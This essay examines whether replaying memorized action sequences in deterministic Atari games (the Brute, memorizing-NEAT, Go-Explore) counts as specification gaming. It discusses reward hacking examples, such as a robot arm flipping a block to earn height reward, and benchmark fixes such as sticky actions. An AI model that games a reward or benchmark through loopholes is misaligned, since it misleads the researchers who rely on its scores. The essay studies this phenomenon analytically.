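# Whether exploiting environment determinism counts as specification gaming

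## What does it mean to exploit determinism in an Atari game?

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is software that turns games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, into test problems for learning programs. A program plays a game with the score as its reward, and researchers compare programs by their scores. In the original ALE, a game unfolded identically whenever the player pressed the same buttons at the same moments, so a program could search for a good sequence of joystick moves, store it, and play it back without any input from the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) reports that a search program of this kind, called the Brute, outscored the best learning method of its day, which did use the screen, on most of the games in one comparison.

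To judge whether exploiting determinism in an Atari game is cheating or a legitimate way to win, readers need to know something about how the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) works and why its games play out the same way when the same actions are repeated.

### The ALE and its scoring

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2013), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, presented the platform as a way to measure general competency, the ability of a single program to do well across dozens of games without being tailored to any of them. The games suited this purpose because other people had written them for human players, so the experimenters could not have designed them to favour their own methods.

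The ALE runs on Stella, an emulator, or program that reproduces the console's hardware in software. The console had 128 bytes of working memory, and its cartridges typically held two to four kilobytes of game code. The ALE sends joystick input to Stella and passes back the resulting picture, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, for each frame, at 60 frames per second of play. There are 18 possible inputs because the joystick has nine positions, counting the centre, and the player can hold each with or without the fire button.

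Nelson (2021) explains in *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* that the ALE's developers worked through the supported games one by one so that the software reads changes in score from the right place in each game's memory. An episode is one playthrough, which starts from a reset to the same initial configuration every time and usually ends when the player loses the last life.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, has a standard vocabulary for all this. The state is whatever information fixes what can happen next. For a one-player Atari game, Nelson takes it to be the 128 bytes of memory, plus the position of the paddle in the six games that use that dial-like controller. An action is one of the 18 inputs, and the reward is normally the change in score since the previous step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.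 The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, which in the ALE comes to the score for the game. (Many programs train on a discounted sum, in which later points count for less, but researchers report the undiscounted one.)

A single frame of an Atari game shows only part of the game's state. In Pong, for example, it shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) therefore treats frames as observations, which give partial evidence about a state that the program cannot see directly. Most of the difficulty of playing from pixels comes from inferring the state from the frames, and a program that replays a memorized sequence of actions doesn't need to do this at all.

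An environment can respond to the same action in more than one way, so reinforcement learning theory describes it with a transition probability, p(s′ | s, a), which is the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. An environment is deterministic when, for every s and a, a single next state has probability 1. The starting state and the first action then fix the second state, which together with the second action fixes the third, and so on to the end of the game. The ALE was deterministic and always started a game in the same state, so the list of button presses alone determined the final score, and a program that replayed a list would earn the same score again.

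### Open loop and closed loop

Someone can walk to their kitchen in the dark by taking nine steps, turning left, and taking four more. This is an open-loop policy, a fixed sequence of actions carried out regardless of what is observed. With the light on, the same person would steer by sight. This is a closed-loop policy, which chooses each action from the current observation. Both policies work on an ordinary night, but if a guest has left a suitcase in the hall, only the closed-loop policy gets the person to the kitchen.

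Open-loop play can be as simple as holding a single input for the whole game. Bellemare and colleagues included this policy among their baselines and reported the best score that any one input achieved. In Asterix that score was 650, while a human beginner averaged 620 over five games. In Seaquest the best single input scored 160 and the beginner averaged 156. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, pressing nothing was the best policy, learning programs included, because a player who does not play loses no points.

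Exploiting determinism means relying on a sequence of actions that earns its score because the game will run exactly as it ran before. A pure case is a run through Space Invaders that fires at the spot where an alien will be in forty seconds, based on an earlier run. Holding one button down is not enough to qualify. Bellemare and colleagues compared a policy that always holds one input with a variant that holds it 95 percent of the time and otherwise presses something at random. In Asterix, the variant scored 338, down from 650. The higher score may have depended partly on exact repetition, though the random moves may also have been bad ones. In Seaquest, the score rose from 160 to 451, so the constant policy's score there did not depend on the game running the same way twice.

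Finding such a sequence takes work. Bellemare and colleagues calculated that, with 18 possible inputs at every frame, looking one second ahead by brute force would require 18^60, or about 10^75, simulation steps. That number overstates the problem, because many inputs make no difference. Nelson points out that Q*bert ignores the joystick for several frames while the character jumps, and that the fire button in Space Invaders does nothing while a shot is in the air. Nelson counted the distinct states a player could reach from the start of each of 103 games and found a median of 1.19 new states per state. At that rate, sixty frames lead to about 34,000 new states. This is a rough extrapolation from the opening moments of the median game, and an episode in the original tests could run to 18,000 frames, so searching a whole game exhaustively was still impractical. But the smaller number of states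 helps explain how a crude search that keeps its best run so far and occasionally varies it could make progress.

### Why the games repeat themselves

When people played Atari games in the 1980s, the games varied from one play to the next. In Adventure, a bat steals objects and hides them around the map at random, and in River Raid, the enemy's movements vary. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain where this variety came from and why it disappeared when programs played the games instead of people.

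The console gave programmers no ready source of randomness, so they commonly used a linear feedback shift register. This is a short row of bits that shifts one place at each step and fills the gap with a bit computed from the others. The starting value, called the seed, completely determines the output, even though the output looks scrambled. Programmers had to write the seed into the cartridge. *Entombed* (2018), a study of the Atari game of that name, reconstructs the game's number generator, which works differently but has the same limitation. The game copies one byte into both halves of a 16-bit seed, so there are only 256 possible seeds, each of which yields one fixed stream of numbers.

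Without a further step, every cartridge would have played the same game each time someone switched it on. The programmers fixed this by advancing the register once per frame even while the title screen was showing. People take varying amounts of time to start playing, and at 60 frames a second, a variation of one second spreads the start over about sixty points in the stream, enough to make the bat seem unpredictable. Other games drew on the player's moves during play for the same purpose, so in both cases the randomness came from the player.

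Unlike a human player, a program can reliably begin on the same frame after every reset. If it then repeats the same moves, any randomness that the game derives from those moves repeats too. A few games, such as Breakout, stay frozen until the player presses a button, and the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, part of the ALE's official documentation, recommends pressing it right after the reset. This is sensible advice for a researcher who wants the episode to start, but it also removes the delay that early Atari programmers relied on.

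Machado and colleagues' claim that the console had no source of randomness needs a small qualification. In the forum thread *do emulators nullify randomization routines* (accousticguitar, 2007), Atari programmers identified at least one game, Berzerk, that reads a hardware chip at start-up, and suggested that an emulator may not always behave like the real console in this respect. One programmer still recommended the player's timing as the best source of randomness, and had used it in a version of Hunt the Wumpus.

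The emulated version was not perfectly repeatable either. Nelson reports that bugs and the complexity of emulation often made the ALE less deterministic than it should have been, and quotes Bellemare as calling its determinism "brittle at best". Nelson tested this by counting the first 10,000 states of each game with two standard search methods, which should agree exactly if the same moves always lead to the same state. They disagreed on 10 of 103 games, even after a patch that fixed most of the known faults. Only two of the disagreements, in Pitfall II and Space War, were large enough to matter for Nelson's purposes. A stored sequence of moves could therefore occasionally fail because of the emulator rather than the game, but evidently not often enough to spoil the strategy.

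Researchers have since added a setting called sticky actions, which makes the game occasionally repeat the previous move instead of the chosen one. The Farama Foundation still offers a predictable version with that setting at zero. It describes this version as the most popular one and warns that a program can reach top scores by memorizing moves.

### Gaming, solution or flaw

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that meets the literal objective without bringing about the intended outcome. Reward hacking is often a synonym: *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that satisfy the letter of a task without solving it as its designers intended. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom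 face, so it flipped the block over.

Anyone watching the arm can see that it hasn't built a stack, but a good memorized run of Space Invaders shows no such failure. The cannon dodges bullets and shoots down aliens, and the program earns its points within the rules of the game. Any fault would have to lie in how the program chose its moves.

One view is that this is still specification gaming. The literal objective was a high score, but the designers wanted evidence of general competence, and an agent can get the score by replay without having that competence. Hausknecht and Stone questioned whether an agent can count as general if it is memorizing many deterministic games.

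The opposite view is that the replay is a legitimate solution, because the problem was to get as many points as possible in this game from this starting position, and the program did so. *Classical Planning with Simulators*, by Lipovetzky, Ramirez and Geffner, treats ALE games as planning problems because they have a known initial state and actions with deterministic effects. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* explains that sticky actions are meant to separate research on optimizing trajectories from research on robust controllers. Reinforcement learning researchers more often want robust controllers, but optimizing trajectories is also a legitimate field of research.

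The replay may instead be evidence of a flaw in the benchmark's design. On this view, the ALE let a program reach a high score without the ability that the score was supposed to measure, and the people who built and used the benchmark are responsible.

These verdicts are compatible. Specification gaming requires success at the literal objective, so anyone who calls the replay gaming already accepts that it solves the stated problem. Krakovna and colleagues also count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, so a program can game the specification by exploiting a flaw in the environment. The disagreement is over what the designers intended. If they only ever wanted the ALE to test for a high score in a fixed game, the replay does what they intended, and neither the charge of gaming nor the complaint about the benchmark holds. Krakovna and colleagues come close to this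 position. They write that when researchers use Atari games to find out whether an algorithm can solve difficult tasks, it is "unimportant in this context" whether the algorithm succeeded through a loophole.

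## How well do memorized sequences score, and what breaks them?

The Brute is the clearest case of playing Atari games from memory. Some of the researchers who built the ALE wrote it to exploit determinism, and Machado and colleagues describe how it works in enough detail to explain why it can score well and why a little randomness ruins its performance.

### How the Brute finds a sequence

The Brute stores its experience of a game as a tree. The root is the start of the game, and every other node is a history, the complete record of actions and frames up to that moment. Two histories that end in the same position are still separate nodes. The Brute uses frames only to check whether it has been at exactly this node before, and does not identify objects in them, such as aliens or bullets.

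In a random environment, a program has to try an action many times to learn how often each result follows. In the deterministic ALE, one try was enough, and the Brute could return to any node by repeating the actions that led there.

After each episode, the Brute works backwards from the last move to the first and updates its estimate of what each action is worth. If r(h, a) is the reward for taking action a after history h, and h′ is a history that can follow, the estimate is

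q̂(h, a) = r(h, a) + γ Σ p(h′ | h, a) max q̂(h′, b)

where the sum runs over the possible histories h′ and the maximum over the next actions b. The Brute sets γ, the discount factor, to 1, so later points count in full. In a deterministic game only one h′ can follow, so the equation shrinks to

q̂(h, a) = r(h, a) + max q̂(h′, b)

The Brute estimates an action's value as the points it earns immediately plus the most the Brute has ever earned from that point on. Untried actions have a value of minus infinity, so they never rank above tried ones. The estimate can be too low, because the Brute may not have found the best continuation, but in a deterministic game it is never too high.

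Suppose a game lasts three moves. In the first episode the Brute plays left, fire, left, and only the shot scores, for 10 points. Each move is worth the points scored from that move onward, so the opening move and the shot are each worth 10 and the last move is worth 0. In a later episode the Brute plays left, right, fire, and the last move scores 30. The opening move is now worth 30, the larger of the two totals that have followed it, and the Brute's preferred run becomes left, right, fire.

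To come across better runs at all, the Brute sometimes acts at random. In the experiments it did so at each node with probability

ε(h) = 0.005 / log(n(h) + 2)

where n(h) is the number of earlier visits to that node. (The paper's general description of the algorithm has 0.05 in place of 0.005.) If the logarithm is the natural one, the chance is about 1 in 220 at a node with one earlier visit and 1 in 1,400 at a node with a thousand. A full-length episode contained 3,600 decisions, so the Brute nearly always departed from its best run somewhere. A departure usually leads to a node where it has tried nothing. All the actions there tie at minus infinity, and the Brute breaks ties at random, so it plays randomly from that point until the game ends. Most of these endings are worse than the old one. When one is better, it becomes part of the best run.

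Machado and colleagues justify such a narrow search by arguing that in most Atari games a single action has little effect, and what matters is reaching some larger goal. The search takes more computation when single actions do matter. *Frog Soup* (Li, Hao and Fulop, 2025) describes a similar program for Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river by jumping between logs and turtles. Unlike the Brute, this program saved the emulator's state at every frame, so it could return to any earlier frame without replaying the game from the start. It found a way across the road and two rows into the river in 35 simulated steps, for a score of 8. Getting one row further took at least 1,320 more steps and 23 minutes, and the search for a tenth point ran out of memory.

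Even so, Li and colleagues estimate that a program could score 32 to 36 over a whole game by repeating the moves the search found, once for each of the frog's four lives. They also had o3-mini, a language model from OpenAI, play Frogger from a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. Its best score was 45, or 32 when they didn't show it the rewards for its past moves.

### Adding noise to the joystick

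In the 2015 comparison across 55 games, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 and the best planner on 11. A planner can try out moves in the emulator before committing to one, whereas the Brute can only restart the game, so 11 wins is a respectable result for such a crude method.

Machado and colleagues wanted a version of the ALE in which a program could not do this well by memory alone. They also wanted the games to stay about as hard as before for programs that did not rely on determinism, and they wanted to leave the emulator itself untouched. Their solution was sticky actions, which interfere with the joystick input on its way to the game. If the program chooses action a at time t, the action A that the game receives is

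A(t) = a with probability 1 − ς

A(t) = A(t − 1) with probability ς

The stickiness, ς, is the chance that the game repeats the previous action. Machado and colleagues recommend 0.25. The game makes a new random draw at every frame, so the chance that a new action takes effect exactly k frames late is ς^k(1 − ς), provided the program keeps sending it. At a stickiness of 0.25, the average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds.

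A player watching the screen can easily tolerate that, but a stored sequence may not. If ten changes of action must each land on one exact frame, the sequence succeeds with probability 0.75^10, or about 0.06. With a hundred such changes, the probability is about 3 in 10 trillion. These probabilities depend heavily on how exact the timing has to be. If each of the ten changes can arrive up to one frame late without harm, the probability of success rises to 0.52.

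Hausknecht and Stone point out that repeating actions at random would have no effect on a policy that holds one input for the whole game. Sticky actions therefore stop only the open-loop policies that depend on timing.

A longer random delay would also disrupt a stored sequence, but it would hinder other programs more than sticky actions do. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by hopping off the edge. With sticky actions, a program about to land on the edge can release the joystick, and the release will very probably take effect in time. With a random delay, the old action continues until the delay ends, even if the program has already chosen a new one, so the character may hop off the edge.

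### Scores with and without noise

Machado and colleagues tested the Brute against two learning methods on five games. DQN (Deep Q-Network) is a neural network that learns from the screen how much each action is worth. Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST learns the same thing with a simpler formula, from a fixed set of features that describe the relative positions of blobs of colour. Each program played 50 million frames, over nine days of continuous play, and its result was its average score in the last 100 episodes. The table gives the mean over 24 trials for the Brute and Sarsa(λ), and over five for DQN, which needed more computation.

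| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ), no noise | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

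Without noise, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. It scored less than both learning methods in the other three games, and it barely scored in Freeway, where the player gets a point each time a chicken crosses a road. Random joystick moves push the chicken back about as often as forward, and until the Brute scores, all its runs are tied at zero, so it has no better run to build on. This probably explains the poor Freeway result, though Machado and colleagues don't discuss the reason. In Space Invaders, a random shot often hits something, so the Brute can improve its best run a little at a time.

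The two tests used different scoring procedures and different opponents, which may explain why the Brute won 45 of 55 games in the first but lost three of five in the second. The later procedure also put the Brute at a disadvantage because it counted the last 100 episodes, including those the Brute spoiled by taking random actions. A straight replay of its best run would have scored at least as much as the table shows and probably a good deal more.

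With sticky actions, the Brute lost more than 60 percent of its score in every game and 96 percent in Asterix. The learning methods kept at least 80 percent of their scores in every game. DQN's small gains in Seaquest and Space Invaders were well within the variation between trials.

The Brute scored 6,909 points on Asterix without sticky actions and 308 with them. Machado and colleagues trained each program again from scratch with sticky actions on, so the table compares what three algorithms can learn in each setting, not how a memorized sequence scores when noise is added. The Brute had 50 million noisy frames in which to adapt, and its equation allows for chance, because p(h′ | h, a) can record how often each result has followed an action.

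The Brute still failed because it treats every history as unique. One late joystick move can change a frame and lead to a new node, where the Brute has no stored values and plays at random. To do better, it would have to generalize from similar situations, as the learning methods do. The scores fit this explanation. Its 308 points in Asterix were less than half the 650 that Bellemare and colleagues got by holding a single input all game.

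The noise also lowered the learning methods' scores. Sarsa(λ) lost almost a fifth of its score in Asterix and Space Invaders, a little more than one would hope, since the noise was not supposed to hurt methods that don't exploit determinism. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a software framework for reinforcement learning research, found a similar pattern when it tested DQN and a refined version of it called Rainbow. Sticky actions usually lowered their scores somewhat, but Rainbow still scored higher than DQN.

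*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that a much stronger program still beat the human baseline with sticky actions on, though its average scores were slightly lower. The paper attributes the drop to the way part of the program learned. That part predicted which action the program had just taken, and sticky actions made some of the recorded actions wrong because the game had received a different one. If that is right, memorization may not account for all of a drop in score under sticky actions.

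### Disturbing a program that has already learned

To find out what noise does to a finished policy, someone has to train the policy without noise and then add it. Hausknecht and Stone had done this three years earlier. They took a program called memorizing-NEAT, which they had produced by evolution, breeding neural networks over many generations on fully deterministic games. Its counterpart, randomized-NEAT, had evolved on the same games with a random action thrown in 0.5 percent of the time. They ran both on 61 games under three kinds of disturbance:

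- The game began with a random number of frames, from 0 to 499, in which the program did nothing.
- At each frame, a random action replaced the chosen one with some small probability.
- At each frame, the previous action was repeated with some small probability, which is the same idea as sticky actions.

Without any disturbance, memorizing-NEAT outscored randomized-NEAT. Random actions drastically lowered its scores even at a rate of 0.5 percent, or about one random input every three seconds. Random starts changed its score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. Of the three disturbances, repeated actions hurt memorizing-NEAT the most but hardly affected randomized-NEAT. Hausknecht and Stone therefore preferred them to random starts, which also hurt randomized-NEAT quite badly.

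The experiment evaluated each program only once per game in each condition, but the contrast between the two programs across 61 games is hard to attribute to luck. The experiment also shows that a program can memorize without storing a list of moves, since Memorizing-NEAT was a neural network. Its scores on the deterministic games were better than the other program's and did not reveal how fragile it was.

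### Why random starts are only a partial remedy

Before sticky actions, researchers often tried to discourage memorization by varying the start of the game. DQN's developers had the program do nothing for a random number of frames. Other researchers started the program from positions that a human player had reached. Either method defeats a program that always plays the same stored sequence.

But the game is still deterministic once it is under way. If there are 31 possible starts, a program can memorize 31 sequences, identify the start from the opening frames, and replay the matching sequence. These starts add 31 branches near the root of the Brute's tree and no randomness anywhere else. Fifty million frames are enough for at least 2,700 episodes, or nearly 90 for each start. Sticky actions can create new branches at every change of action throughout the game, so there are soon more possible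 histories than any amount of practice could cover.

Machado and colleagues say that programs like the Brute still perform well with random starts, although they give no scores for this. Random starts did hurt memorizing-NEAT's performance, but that program had evolved with a single start and was then tested on hundreds of new ones, whereas the Brute would have been able to train on all of them.

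In Freeway, doing nothing at the start has no effect, according to Machado and colleagues. Random starts still let a program trigger bugs that need a perfectly timed series of moves, and Q*bert has at least one such bug. With human starts, scores from different positions are not comparable. A player can score 21 points in a full game of Pong, but not in a game that starts with half of the points already played. Castro recommends no method on its own and observes that sticky actions combined with random starts are particularly good at preventing trivial open-loop solutions.

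Not everyone has adopted them. In his *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, written for a 2025 talk, John Carmack, the game programmer who founded the AI company Keen Technologies, points out that results on Atari 100k still come from deterministic games. Atari 100k is a popular benchmark for programs that learn from a small amount of play. Carmack also writes that a program that looks only at its own past actions, which is the Brute's approach, can learn a deterministic game but is useless with the slightest noise.

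### Real joysticks and real consoles

Sticky actions simply imitate the imprecision of a physical controller. Keen Technologies has built robots that watch the screen through a camera and play Atari games with an actual joystick. The robot in Carmack's talk played on an Atari 2600+, a modern console that runs the old games in an emulator. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that costs under $1,000 to build and plays games from the ALE running on a small computer. The robot takes about 165 milliseconds, or ten frames of the game, to move the joystick after something appears on the screen.

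Javed and colleagues trained programs on six games for six hours each on one robot, then moved the finished policies to a second robot of identical design. The policies did worse on the second robot in all six games. In Pong, the program moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. Although these programs received the screen as input throughout, they still depended on the exact timing of one machine. In a further test on two games, scores improved when the programs continued learning on the new robot.

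A stored sequence can't correct itself, so it should do worse still on such a robot. Nobody seems to have tried this, and Javed and colleagues leave it to future work to test how policies trained for a long time in simulation would do on their robots. The closest evidence is *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for an Arcade-Playing Robot*, an undated account of a hobby-sized project in which a robot trained in an emulator and then played Pong with an arcade stick. A policy trained with a constant delay did badly on the robot. The developer then timed about 1,100 movements of the real arm and trained a new policy with delays that varied in the same way. Training took about 500 million steps, compared with 3 million with no delay.

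The new policy won on the robot by finding a spot where the paddle hardly had to move. The developer says it "essentially broke the game". Noise of this kind evidently rules out only exploits that need precise timing.

Real hardware does not by itself make a game unpredictable. TASVideos, a website for speedruns built frame by frame in an emulator, lists runs of Adventure and Dragster that also work on a real Atari 2600. These runs are fixed sequences of inputs, which sticky actions are meant to defeat. They work because an electronic device replaces the joystick and feeds the console each stored input at the right moment. According to the site's guide to console verification, such devices stay synchronized by tracking when the console reads its controller, or by following the video signal or the processor's clock. The runs fail if the emulator's timing differed from the console's. The Dragster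 run finishes the race in 5.57 seconds, and anyone with the right equipment can repeat it.

Modern games are often harder to repeat, even in software. *DSLE* (2026), which presents a test environment built on the action game Dark Souls, tested this by starting ten fights against the same boss from the same saved game and entering the same moves each time, without trying to control the game's internal timing or randomness. The fights began to differ at the twelfth move and ended after 134 to 200 moves. A program could still memorize the boss's entrance, but it would have to respond to what happens in the rest of the fight.

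## Is a memorized sequence a correct solution to the stated problem?

The original Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) didn't have sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action and so break a memorized sequence. Its stated objective was the score in one episode. By that standard, a memorized sequence is a legitimate solution, and a program that watches the screen can't score higher than the best such sequence.

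### Why watching can't raise the best possible score

The proof depends on three conditions: every episode starts in the same state, and each action in each state leads to exactly one next state and earns a fixed number of points. The original ALE met all three, apart from occasional emulator faults.

Suppose a policy π watches the screen and makes no random choices. Let it play one episode and write down its actions, a₀, a₁ and so on to the end. Then restart the game, switch off the screen and play the list. The first action is the same action in the same state, so it earns the same points and leads to the same second state. The second action on the list is the one π chose in that state, so it also earns the same points and leads to the same third state. This continues until the episode ends, which gives

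R(a₀, a₁, …) = J(π)

where R is the score of the list and J(π) is the score of the policy. Every such policy has a list that does equally well, so the best list does at least as well as the best policy. A best list must exist, because an episode of N frames allows at most 18^N lists, an enormous number but a finite one.

A policy that makes random choices may produce a different list each time it plays. Let P(u) be the probability that it produces the list u. The game adds no randomness of its own, so each list always gets the same score, and the policy's expected score is an average over lists:

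J(π) = Σ P(u) R(u) ≤ max R(u)

An average can't be larger than the largest number in it. If a policy tosses a coin and plays a 900-point run on heads and a 500-point run on tails, it averages 700 points. It would do better to play the 900-point run every time.

Control theorists take this for granted. Bertsekas (2017), in *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming*, remarks in passing that in a deterministic problem, the lowest cost that any feedback policy can achieve is identical to the lowest cost that an open-loop sequence can achieve. (Control theorists usually minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards, which only reverses the sign.)

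A program may still not find the best list, as the Brute's poor score in Freeway shows. A list is also less useful than a policy when something goes wrong. *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control* (Bertsekas, 2019) gives the example of a machine that has to perform four operations, with A before B and C before D, where each start and changeover has a cost. The cheapest order is CABD, which costs 10. Bertsekas finds it by working backwards from the end, which also gives the cheapest way to finish from every partly completed schedule. If an operator starts with A by mistake, the list CABD is no help, but the backward calculation shows that the best continuation is C, B, D, for a total cost of 13.

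The list still completely answers the original question of how to schedule the four operations from the beginning. Someone who objects that a memorized Atari run can't recover from a disturbance wants the equivalent of the full calculation. That is reasonable, but the score in the original ALE didn't depend on being able to recover.

### A game with ten lights

In a simple ten-round game, a light shows left or right each round, and the player earns a point for pressing the matching button. If the game is deterministic and the lights always come in the same order, a player who watches the lights and a player who has memorized the order and never looks will both score 10, so their scores don't distinguish them.

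Now suppose a coin toss decides each light. The player who watches still scores 10. Any fixed list of presses has a one-half chance of matching each light, so it averages 5. It gets all ten right in one game out of 1,024 on average.

With a little randomness, the difference is small. If the lights follow the usual order but each has a 5 percent chance of switching, the memorized list averages 9.5 points. Small disturbances affect memorized Atari runs much more because one late move can change everything that follows, whereas a wrong press in the light game loses one point and doesn't affect the next round.

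Randomness can also change which plan is best. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example with two moves, each either up or down. Going down first earns 20 whatever the player does next. Going up first leads at random to one of two places. The player must then go up in one place and down in the other to earn 30, and the wrong choice earns nothing. A fixed plan that begins with up averages 15, so the best fixed plan goes down first and earns 20. A player who can see where the first move led goes up first and earns 30 every time. Without the randomness, a fixed plan could also earn 30.

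### Where people accept precomputed moves

Engineers often choose open-loop control. Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2024), in *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, study learning problems with the same three conditions as the proof above, and their algorithms learn a fixed sequence of actions. They point out that a machine without sensors is cheaper and can act faster because it doesn't wait for measurements. The search is also simpler, since it only has to find one action for each time step instead of one for each state the machine might be in. One of their test problems is to swing a pendulum up until it stands on end. A fixed sequence can do this flawlessly if nothing disturbs the pendulum.

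The algorithms Eberhard and colleagues use observe the pendulum during training, and only the finished sequence runs without feedback. The researchers state that open-loop control can't react to unpredictable events, so a user knows when not to rely on it.

Control without sensors sometimes works better than control with them, even on real machines. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues, 2023) describes a cat-sized, four-legged robot that walked by moving each joint along a precomputed wave. The paper compares this gait with a policy that received the joints' positions and speeds and was trained with SAC, a standard learning method. In simulation, the learned policy was faster, at 0.81 metres per second against 0.55. On the real robot, it reached only 0.04 metres per second, while the precomputed gait reached 0.36, the fastest walk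 on record for that robot. In separate simulated tests, broken sensors made no difference to the precomputed gaits, but external pushes slowed them.

So acting without observing the environment isn't inherently wrong. But the robot differs from the memorized Atari run in two ways that weaken its support for that run. Its gait kept working when the real robot behaved differently from the simulated one, so it didn't rely on exact repetition. The robot also used some feedback, since a simple controller turned the planned joint positions into motor forces, which normally involves measuring how far each joint is from its target.

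Some software agents work open-loop too. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of HuggingGPT, in which a language model plans a whole series of tasks from the user's request and doesn't revise the plan as results come in. The survey treats this as one of two basic designs.

The closest precedent is the tool-assisted speedrun, which uses a stored series of inputs to try to finish a game as fast as possible. Examples include the runs of Adventure and Dragster on TASVideos. People making these runs can reload a saved game whenever a move turns out badly.

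TASVideos, a site for tool-assisted speedruns, doesn't allow standard runs to use devices that alter the game's memory or code, and a run has to play back correctly from start to finish. Runs may exploit glitches in the game itself, but not glitches that happen only in an emulator. The site tells people who think exploiting a game's glitches spoils it that "we are not breaking the games, just your notion of them". Most memorized Atari runs would be acceptable under these rules, because the predictability they exploit comes mainly from the games' own code rather than the emulator.

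Speedrunners do, however, separate these runs from ordinary ones. *Definition of "tool assisted"*, a page on the leaderboard site speedrun.com, gives them their own category. It also counts a run as tool-assisted if a human player uses saved games to undo mistakes or a precise timer to count frames, but it allows notes on paper. Submitting a stored run as live play would be fraudulent, even though its inputs would be the same. Similarly, the Brute's Atari scores would belong with those of other search programs. They would be misleading only in a table of programs that are supposed to play from the screen.

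### Two perspectives on a loophole

Krakovna and colleagues point out that, in specification gaming generally, the same behaviour can be a success for one purpose and a failure for another. They describe a loophole as "unimportant in this context" when discussing researchers who develop reinforcement learning algorithms and want programs that learn to achieve whatever objective they are given. If a program achieves its objective in an unexpected way, they call this "a good sign" because it shows that the algorithm is good at finding solutions.

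Krakovna and colleagues also consider the perspective of someone who needs an agent to achieve a particular result. A person who wants a stack of blocks isn't helped by an ingenious way to earn the points without building one. Even then, the researchers blame the people who specified the task rather than the learning algorithm, which did what it was supposed to do with a faulty objective.

The first perspective gives the memorized Atari run only limited support. If researchers want to know whether an algorithm can solve difficult tasks, a loophole doesn't matter as long as finding it is also difficult. But if the loophole makes the task much easier, a high score no longer shows that the algorithm can solve difficult tasks. In the light game with a fixed order, a player who can't see could score 10 by memorizing the order. That player would have solved the game as stated, but a researcher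 couldn't use the score to judge the player's eyesight.

Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum. They put Move 37 at the desirable end. The Go program AlphaGo played this move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and it astonished human experts and proved pivotal. They put the robot arm that flipped the red block over instead of stacking it at the other end. AlphaGo's developers wanted it to win at Go, but the arm was rewarded for the height of the block's bottom face, which was a poor measure of whether the block had been stacked.

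They admit that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them", and the memorized run is hard to place. Someone who watches it clear a screen of aliens with perfectly timed shots might put it close to Move 37. If they then delay one alien by a few frames and see the cannon keep firing at empty space, they might put it closer to the flipped block. The original run is the same in both cases, and where it belongs depends on whether the designers wanted one well-played game or an agent that can still play well when the game changes.

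### Using determinism only to find the solution

A program can depend on determinism while it looks for a solution, while it carries the solution out, or both. In *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore*, Irpan recalls a Ms. Pac-Man program that needed determinism to carry out its solution. Whenever it completed a level, it saved its moves and replayed them each time it returned to that level. It scored 1 million points with replaying and about 25,000 without it, compared with a human high score of 266,330.

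Go-Explore, a method from Uber AI Labs, was an attempt to use determinism only in the search. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, tested it on two Atari games in which points are so rare that ordinary learning programs hardly ever find any. Go-Explore's first phase resembles the Brute's search. The program keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, with the best sequence of moves to each. It picks one, returns to it by loading a saved state of the emulator, plays random moves from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. To decide what counts as new, the basic version shrinks each frame to an 11-by-8-pixel grey image.

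This produces fragile memorized sequences, so the second phase uses several of them as demonstrations to train a neural network to play from the screen. Training starts near the end of a demonstration. Once the network can reliably finish from there, the starting point moves earlier and earlier until the network can play from the beginning. The games in this phase had random starts, so the network had to handle some variation.

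In Montezuma's Revenge, the networks averaged 35,410 points, while the best earlier result was 11,347. When the search used some knowledge of the game, such as the character's position and the number of keys held, the networks averaged 469,209.

The Register (2018) reported that some people were unconvinced because the method worked on a deterministic game. Irpan objected that the comparison was unfair, since the earlier record came from a program that had to deal with sticky actions. But Irpan was more concerned about the search itself. Many problems don't let a program return to an earlier state at will, and a solution found in a deterministic game may not work anywhere else.

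Irpan's example is an archer with two targets, one with a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and the other with a wide bullseye worth 50. Without wind, the search will choose the tiny bullseye. In a strong wind, the archer might hit the tiny bullseye one time in ten and the wide one nine times in ten, for average scores of 10 and 45. Go-Explore's second phase would then train the archer to hit the wrong target.

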